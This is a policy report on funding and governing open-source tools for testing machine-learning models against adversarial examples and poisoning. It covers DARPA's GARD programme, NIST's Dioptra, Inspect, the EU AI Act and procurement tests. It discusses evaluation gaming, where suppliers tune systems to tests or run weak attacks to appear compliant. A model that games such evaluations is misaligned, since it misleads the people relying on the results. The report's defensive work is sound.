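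Most of this work protects the software around a model or describes risks. None of the four bodies appears to maintain a general library like ART for evasion and poisoning attacks. One of them could adopt attacks from inactive libraries and keep them working in one place.

### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has produced

The alliance launched on 27 July and had grown to more than 120 member organisations by 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon and Visa were among the new members. On 2 September it moved to the Linux Foundation, which had joined as a partner at the launch.

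The many tools listed in NVIDIA's August announcement are members' own projects. garak and PyRIT, for example, had been free since at least 2024. The safetensors format, which Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists among the contributions, is also older than the alliance, so none of the three is the alliance's own output. The move to the Linux Foundation changed who governs the alliance, but the announcements don't show that it changed who controls garak or PyRIT.

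The Open Secure AI Alliance's main joint product so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the only proposal on its page *AI security has to be built in the open*. Under the draft, companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. Reviewers would examine the records, including prompts, tool calls and software versions, for recurring failures. They would then publish advice and, in some cases, reusable tests. For instance, if an agent had reached a real system by mistake, they might advise blocking all network connections except those on an approved list.

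The reusable tests could be the most valuable part, because maintainers could add them to scanners such as garak. Public attack collections are mostly prompts that researchers invented, so attacks from real incidents would be a useful addition. But the scheme depends on companies admitting failures that could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits. It was still a draft when the alliance moved, so its value is unproven.

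Companies can contribute tools to such an alliance that volunteers usually can't. Uber has released parts of a system that detects attacks on AI agents. It runs the system on 30,000 of its own devices, covering more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Few academic projects have been tested at that scale. Mistral released a safety classifier with open weights, so anyone can run it without sending text to the company.

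The members also have products to sell. CrowdStrike's entry in NVIDIA's list includes published research, but also a 96% accuracy figure from the company's own tests of a feature for its commercial software. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of NVIDIA's OpenShell, and Okta is building examples for it, so wider use of either would spread NVIDIA's software too. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models, and the alliance promotes open models as a basis for security.

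The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members. Both sell access to models whose parameters they keep private, so they have a commercial interest on the other side of the argument for open models. The Linux Foundation isn't neutral on that argument either, since it titled its launch statement *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It can still be neutral between the alliance's members.

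Developers can use the tools without resolving these disputes. They only need to check whether a tool works without its maker's other products and whether anyone outside the company can approve changes. If only the maker can approve them, the tool's future depends on that company's budget, as ART's may still depend on IBM's.

### Paying for upkeep

There are four common ways to pay for maintenance. The examples show the scale of each funding source, but only some of the money goes to maintainers.

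| Source | Example | Sum | Drawback for a small library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | Commitments from OpenSSF's members, which the Linux Foundation announced in October 2021 | $10 million | Often pay for shared programmes rather than one project's upkeep |
| Grants | Seven AI and cloud organisations, March 2026 | $12.5 million | End after a fixed period, and tend to favour widely used software |
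| Public funds | Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund to the GNOME desktop project, 2023 | €1 million | Require applications and reports that a volunteer may have no time to write |
| Paid editions | GitLab's revenue for the year to January 2025 | $759 million | Need customers, and may move the best features out of the free edition |

The March 2026 grants came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Google DeepMind to Google's parent company, so the money came from five corporate groups. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, manages the money with OpenSSF. The grants are for open-source security in general, so testing libraries for machine learning have to compete for them with software that far more people use.

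Supporting those libraries would be cheap by comparison. If a half-time engineer costs $100,000 a year, one for each of the 28 tools in the study by Owotogbe and colleagues would cost $2.8 million a year, or 22% of the March grants. Paying for all 28 would be wasteful, because many contain the same attacks. For $500,000 a year, five half-time engineers could work on two or three broad libraries and move the best attacks from the others into them.

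Funders should pay for routine maintenance as well as new attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the projects' records for maintenance-related terms and found 320 mentions of programming interfaces and 104 of deprecation, the phasing out of old functions. Half of the closed records about interfaces took less than five days to close, but a few took so long that the average was 54 days. Records about backward compatibility (keeping users' existing code working) took a median of 33 days. Researchers earn little academic credit for maintenance, so grants for it are particularly useful.

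A foundation can also reduce maintenance work. The Linux Foundation hosts both PyTorch and ART, so it could run ART's tests against each new version of PyTorch before release and send the failures to both projects. ART's maintainers would then learn of a break before their users did, and PyTorch's developers could sometimes avoid it.

Companies can also contribute without a foundation. IBM once added ART to its commercial Cloud Pak for Data, and a company that sells a product containing a library could let an engineer work on the library one day a week. The company would get the fixes it needs, and everyone else would get them free. If several companies did this, the library could still be maintained if any one of them lost interest.

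### The EU's duties for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, but it has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. An individual volunteer can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations.

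The Linux Foundation probably fits the definition for ART, since it has supported the library for years and at least one company has included ART in a commercial product. A steward has these duties:

| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Security policy | Write a policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, and keep evidence of it |
| Cooperation | Work with the authorities to reduce risks, and give them the policy on request |
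| Reports of exploited flaws | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and send details within 72 hours, to the extent that the steward takes part in development |
| Reports of severe incidents | Do the same for a serious incident on systems that the steward provides for development |

The first two duties apply from 11 December 2027. The date for the reporting duties is less clear. Article 14, which contains the reporting rules, has applied since 11 September 2026, but its text is about manufacturers. Article 24, which extends these rules to stewards, applies only from December 2027. On a literal reading, none of the four duties binds a steward yet. A foundation should still be ready to report now, because a regulator might apply the earlier date to stewards.

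Authorities can tell a steward to correct a failure, but the Act exempts stewards from its fines. OpenSSF published guides to the Act in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources*.

For a library like ART, the reporting duties would rarely matter. They cover flaws that attackers are already using, and there are no known attacks on the three Kubeflow flaws. A foundation that supplies only legal help and publicity may also be too little involved in development to have to report a flaw. It would still have to report a serious break-in on a build server it ran for the project.

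The security policy will take more work, because a foundation can write one policy for all its projects but needs people in each project to carry it out. For ART, the foundation should have the name of someone who will read a security report the day it arrives, and of a substitute for when that person is away. If a project can't supply either, the foundation could pass the project's security reports to a shared team like the one in Akrites, or warn users that nobody is handling the reports.

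The Act may also help libraries. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must tell the component's maintainers. If it has written a fix, it must share the code with them. A company that sold a product containing ART's Kubeflow component would have to pass on any fix it had written, but one of ART's maintainers would still have to review it and publish a new release.

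## What governments can do

Governments can do several things that open-source foundations can't. They can spend more on tools, build and host tools with their own staff, make testing a legal duty, and refuse to buy systems that nobody has tested. Of these, they have been paying for tools the longest.

### Paying for tools: DARPA's GARD programme

In February 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme on attacks that deceive machine-learning models. The call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set three aims: a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed to measure those defences in realistic scenarios. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world. A team that built defences could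 not also build the testbed, so that no team would evaluate its own work.

The call defined success with four accuracy figures. N is the accuracy of an undefended model without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defence, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. The two main scores were

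DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. DIBD compares this recovery with that of the standard defence. For still images, the DFOM target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last, and the DIBD target rose from 1.3 to 3. For sound and video, the last DIBD target was 100.

The last targets were ambitious, judging by results on CIFAR-10. Suppose an undefended model scores 96% on clean pictures and 0% under attack at 8/255. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.71%, gives a DFOM of 0.77, and a DFOM of 0.95 would take 91.2%. A DIBD of 3 is impossible here, because the model that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, so even a perfect defence that restored the ordinary 95.2% would score only about 2.1. That target made sense only where the standard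 defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, as may happen with stickers and patches. DARPA's web page *GARD* lists the tools the programme produced but gives no final scores.

The teams could use only published attacks in their research. This made open release easier, since the testbed would give attackers little they didn't already have. However, showing that a new defence is weak takes an adaptive attack, which often has to be new as well. The rule could therefore have made some defences look stronger than they were.

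### What GARD released

DARPA (2021) announced four public resources in December, from a group that included IBM, Google, the non-profit MITRE, the contractor Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago. Programme manager Bruce Draper explained in an interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that two of them, ART and Armory, served different users. ART was for developers, who need attacks and defences while they build a model. Armory, the testbed, was for people who test finished systems, including those their organisation has bought.

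ART existed before GARD, which "made it better", Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. Armory was new and used ART's attacks and model wrappers. The tester chose the model, data, attack and defence in a configuration file, and Armory ran the test in a software container, which keeps every program's version fixed. Another team could run the same file and compare results, or change one line to try a different attack.

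The third resource was APRICOT, a dataset for testing whether printed patches can fool object detectors in real scenes. The fourth was a set of tutorials from Google Research built around "test dummies", defences the researchers knew were broken. Each dummy used a common idea, and learners had to find out why it failed.

Draper gave several reasons for releasing all this openly. He pointed to cryptography, where public attempts to break a system have made the technology better. He also wanted defences for AI in place before large-scale attacks began, since computer security had been catching up with attackers ever since people networked their computers. Protecting military systems was not enough, he argued, because an enemy could tie up a city by making privately owned self-driving cars crash. And because countries buy software from one another, safe American software would be of little use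 if it ran beside vulnerable software from elsewhere.

He also hoped that most developers would adopt ART's interfaces. Someone who wrote a defence against a new attack could then pass it quickly to everyone else. But a broken defence could spread just as quickly, so the testing tools mattered at least as much as the defences.

### What happened when the money stopped

DARPA normally starts work on a problem and then leaves it to others, and its programme managers serve for no more than five years. Draper said funding for GARD would end in 2024. He hoped an international community would continue the work, with IBM organising the work on ART and Two Six organising the work on Armory. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

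DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US military. The CDAO was already funding the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a suite of testing tools designed to work together. The first JATIC call to companies covered only image classification and object detection, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*. JATIC also paid for HEART, IBM's smaller version of ART. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million JATIC contract for two more open-source toolkits, one for explaining a model's answers and one for testing how natural changes in images affect them.

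Two Six Technologies began a JATIC version of Armory in 2023 by copying the GARD code to a closed server, because the CDAO team had not yet decided how to handle open-source work. In its *Armory open-source strategy*, the company then proposed making the new version public by the end of 2023 and publishing at least one release a quarter. The package was renamed armory-library because the code had changed so much. A notice on the old project's page directs everyone outside GARD to the new project.

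The first Armory's code last changed on 19 January 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, which includes a copy of the successor's introduction, Two Six archived the old code in 2024. But in August 2025, Ecosyste.ms found that the code was still not marked as archived on GitHub. This makes no practical difference to users, since nobody was developing the code any more.

The successor has not done much better. Ecosyste.ms lists its last release as version 24.6.1, from 26 June 2024, so the quarterly releases lasted only a few months after the public launch. Three people made 73 commits in the year to July 2025, and the last recorded change was in that month. Only five people had opened issues, and at least four of them worked for Two Six. The library also offered only evasion attacks, with poisoning planned for later, although GARD's testbed was meant to cover both.

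Few people seem to use it. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* listed 61 downloads of the new package in a month and 227 of the old one. In 2026, depscope's *armory-library*, a page that rates software packages, still listed 24.6.1 as the latest version and showed three downloads a week. Military testers may have copies on closed networks that these counts miss. But the public figures show no sign of the self-sustaining community that Draper had hoped for.

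### Two objections to paid programmes

GARD supports the objection that a tool stops being maintained when its funding ends. Development of Armory slowed within months of the programme's end. ART lasted longer, perhaps because IBM staff supported it and it had users before GARD, but its development had also slowed or stopped by mid-2026.

The objection is a sound criticism of how governments end programmes, but not a reason to avoid funding tools. While the money lasted, researchers received a common testbed and a better library. Upkeep would have cost far less than development. If a half-time engineer costs $100,000 a year, 1% of the 2024 request would have paid for one year of that engineer's work, and 5% for five years. A funder can set this money aside at the start and pay it only while the project keeps publishing fixes.

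A contract should also say who may approve changes. Two Six lets only its own staff add code to Armory, to keep out malicious or careless changes. But this also prevents outsiders from keeping the project going if the company moves its engineers to other work. Armory's MIT licence lets anyone start a separate copy, but they would have to attract users to it. A funder could avoid this dependence on one company by requiring that a second organisation also have the right to approve changes.

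Another objection is that a military funder will shape tools to military needs. GARD made some effort to prevent this. In its call, it excluded attacks on military systems and extensions to military datasets, and asked for tests on large public image collections such as ImageNet. Google's tutorials and the APRICOT patches are as useful for delivery robots as for military drones.

The objection applies more strongly to later work. JATIC's first call was about computer vision, and both Armory's successor and HEART reflect that. Many companies worry more about poisoning, or work mainly with tables or text. Defence ministries can't be expected to fund tests of models that assess loan applications, but a finance or health ministry could fund tests in its own field, building on ART's existing support for tables instead of starting again.

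### Building and hosting tools: Dioptra

A government agency can also write a tool itself and maintain it as part of its normal work. The US standards institute NIST has done this with Dioptra, a testbed that runs experiments on AI models and records them. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers replace the dataset, model, attack or defence without rebuilding the rest.

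Dioptra runs Python code. As an example, suppose a tester wants to measure a road-sign classifier's robust accuracy at several perturbation budgets. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* gives the procedure in five steps, which here would be:

1. Write Python functions that load the classifier and test images, run PGD and calculate robust accuracy.
2. Register the functions in a plugin, so that other experiments can use them too.
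3. Define an entrypoint, which lists the functions in order and leaves some values open, such as ε.
4. Create an experiment and attach the entrypoint to it.
5. Start a job with a chosen value, such as ε = 8/255, and specify which files to read and save.

The job waits in a queue until a worker, a program in its own software container, is free to run it. Dioptra comes with one worker for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow. To plot robust accuracy against ε, the tester starts more jobs from the same entrypoint with different values of ε. A short text file sets the order of the functions, and Dioptra checks each value's type before passing it from one function to the next.

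Dioptra saves a snapshot of everything that went into each job. If a supplier reports 60% robust accuracy and a customer measures 45%, they can compare the two snapshots and may find, for example, that the supplier ran fewer PGD steps. But a repeatable test can still use a weak attack, so the tester has to choose the attacks and check that they worked.

NIST began developing Dioptra openly in 2022 and took it out of its early test stage on 26 July 2024, as SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports. The release helped NIST meet a requirement of President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but work on Dioptra continued. This suggests that a tool is more likely to last if it is part of an agency's regular work than if it depends on a single programme or order, though a budget cut could still end it.

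NIST's *Dioptra* gives 1.1.0 as the tool's latest version on Python's package index. Dioptra has a web interface, a Python client and user logins, but NIST describes access controls as "coming soon". A laboratory that tests confidential models for several clients should therefore give each client a separate installation.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a toolkit called AI Verify as a pilot in 2022. A year later it published the code and created the AI Verify Foundation, whose members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. The toolkit combines technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with a checklist on how a company manages its AI, and it produces a report without a pass or fail grade. AI Verify was built for models that sort inputs into categories or predict numbers, and the foundation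 later added Project Moonshot for language models.

The UK AI Security Institute published Inspect, its software for evaluating language models, in May 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of prompts or tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that grades the result. The solver can put a single question to the model or run it as an agent that uses tools inside an isolated environment. Inspect saves a log of each attempt, so a tester can read the replies and check the scores.

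| Tool | Best suited to | What the user receives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Repeatable experiments on any model that Python code can reach | Results, with a snapshot of each run | NIST |
| AI Verify | Companies that want to document a predictive model for customers or regulators | A report on technical tests and management practices | A foundation that IMDA owns |
| Inspect | Researchers and security teams who test language models and agents | Scores, with a log of each attempt | The UK AI Security Institute |

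None of the three replaces ART. Dioptra can run ART's attacks, AI Verify covers many subjects besides attacks, and Inspect is for language models. AI Verify probably reaches the widest range of companies, because a manager can use the checklist without knowing any attacks. Inspect covers its own subject in more depth, and its users write many of the tests themselves.

Governments can host tests as well as software. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that runs AI models on data their developers haven't seen, in a closed environment. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the programme's first subjects as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme measures performance, not resistance to attack, but the same arrangement could be used to test models against attacks their developers haven't seen, so that nobody could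 tune a model to them.

People may distrust software from a foreign state, particularly one whose intelligence agencies exploit security flaws. Open code partly addresses this concern, because a company can read Inspect or Dioptra, run it on a machine without internet access and keep the results private. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, moved its own tests to Inspect, which is British, so the distrust is not universal. The concern is harder to address for a hosted test, because the developer has to let a government run the model.

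A foundation helps less than it may seem to if the state owns it. Companies can join Singapore's foundation and advise it, but IMDA keeps control. A government that wants rivals to rely on its tool could give the name and code to an independent foundation, as IBM did with ART. It should keep paying the engineers afterwards, since neutral ownership was not enough to keep ART maintained.

### Requiring tests: the EU, ETSI and NIST

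A law can give developers a reason to test their models, which better tools alone won't do. The EU's AI Act gives them one for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices.

Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These duties are in addition to the Cyber Resilience Act's rules for software in general.

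Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. It does not specify a tool or a pass mark, so the provider chooses the threshold. European standards are meant to supply the details, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also gives providers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

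The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, though the Act doesn't specify which tools qualify. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing.

In January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, with 13 principles. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the standard, developers must test models and systems for security before release, and the organisations that run them must test again before use. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills. Its rules on threat models cover poisoning, and it calls for systems that withstand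 adversarial attacks. Organisations choose the tools and decide which results are acceptable.

NIST is developing overlays that apply SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls US federal agencies must use to protect their computer systems, to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a certain kind of system and explains how to apply them. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, agents and the work of AI developers. The format suits agencies that have security staff but no specialists in attacks on models, because it adds to a procedure the staff already follow.

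| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | ETSI baseline | NIST overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Providers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Meant mainly for organisations that use SP 800-53 |
| Poisoning and adversarial examples | Names both | Covers both, in less detail | Adapts general controls to threats against AI |
| Named tools | None | None | None in the proposal |
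| Pass mark | None | None | None in the proposal, but many controls have blanks for an organisation's own values |

### Why a pass mark is hard to write

Lawmakers have good reason not to require a particular library by name. A law passed in 2021 might well have required CleverHans, which is popular but now inactive. Parliament would then have had to amend the law to let developers use something newer.

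A single pass mark would not work for all models, because no perturbation budget suits every kind and the same robust accuracy can be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for reading road signs. Results also depend on which attacks the developer runs. In the earlier example with two attacks, robust accuracy was 48% under the stronger one alone and 44% under both together. If the pass mark were 45%, the developer could pass by running only one of the attacks, even though the model would fail if tested with both.

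This example supports the objection that companies will run tests only to appear compliant. A provider subject to Article 15 could run one weak attack, file the result and claim to have taken appropriate measures. Even researchers have overestimated their own defences, and a company with a product to ship has less reason than they do to look for a stronger attack.

Regulators can make it harder for developers to pass off a meaningless test as a real one. They could require a short record of the threat model, the perturbation budget, the attacks and their versions, the result for each attack, and the checks for gradient masking. For any unusual defence, they could also require an adaptive attack. An outside tester could then repeat a random sample of the recorded tests. If inspectors checked 5% of systems each year, most companies would not be inspected in a given year, but any of them could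 be. The record would also help honest developers, because a list of required evidence is easier to follow than a duty to be "appropriate".

Even a test run only to meet a requirement has some value if it must include a strong standard attack such as AutoAttack, which would expose the weakest defences. A defence that fails only against an adaptive attack could still pass, so regulators shouldn't call a system secure just because it passes this test.

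### Buying only tested systems

Governments can set more precise terms when they buy a system than when they write a law, because they know what they will use it for. A road agency that buys cameras to read signs could require the cameras to reach a stated accuracy even when stickers cover up to a tenth of the sign. It could test the cameras itself before paying, and again after each update. A supplier that fails would lose the sale, which is a simpler penalty than a fine and needs no new regulator.

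Some tools for checking purchased systems already exist. Draper intended Armory for testers who examine purchased systems as well as their own organisation's, and NIST lists testing during acquisition among Dioptra's uses. CDAO gives military buyers a list of questions, such as whether they have tools to monitor a system continuously and clear signs that it should be retired. The list refers them to JATIC for help with testing.

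In March 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies had asked for a common test system that could run on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. They wanted it to take in new models automatically and keep testing them. They also asked for methods of designing evaluations that included "gaming resistance", meaning protection against suppliers who tune a system to do well on the test.

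A buyer can get some of that protection by keeping part of the test secret. It could tell suppliers the threat model and publish some sample attacks, but base its decision on other attacks and images. It should also ask for the model's parameters, or at least for a supervised white-box test, since black-box queries alone may miss weaknesses. Some suppliers will refuse to hand over a valuable model. The buyer and supplier could then agree on a laboratory that runs the test and reports only the results.

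Strict contract terms can shut out small suppliers. If a thorough test costs $50,000, it adds 0.5% to the price of a $10 million contract but doubles the price of a $50,000 one. For small contracts, the government could pay for the test itself or accept a recent test result for the same model and a similar use.

Other buyers would benefit if governments published their test results for ordinary commercial products, leaving out the working attacks and anything specific to military use. A small firm can't make a large supplier test its model, but it could read what a government found when it tested the same product.
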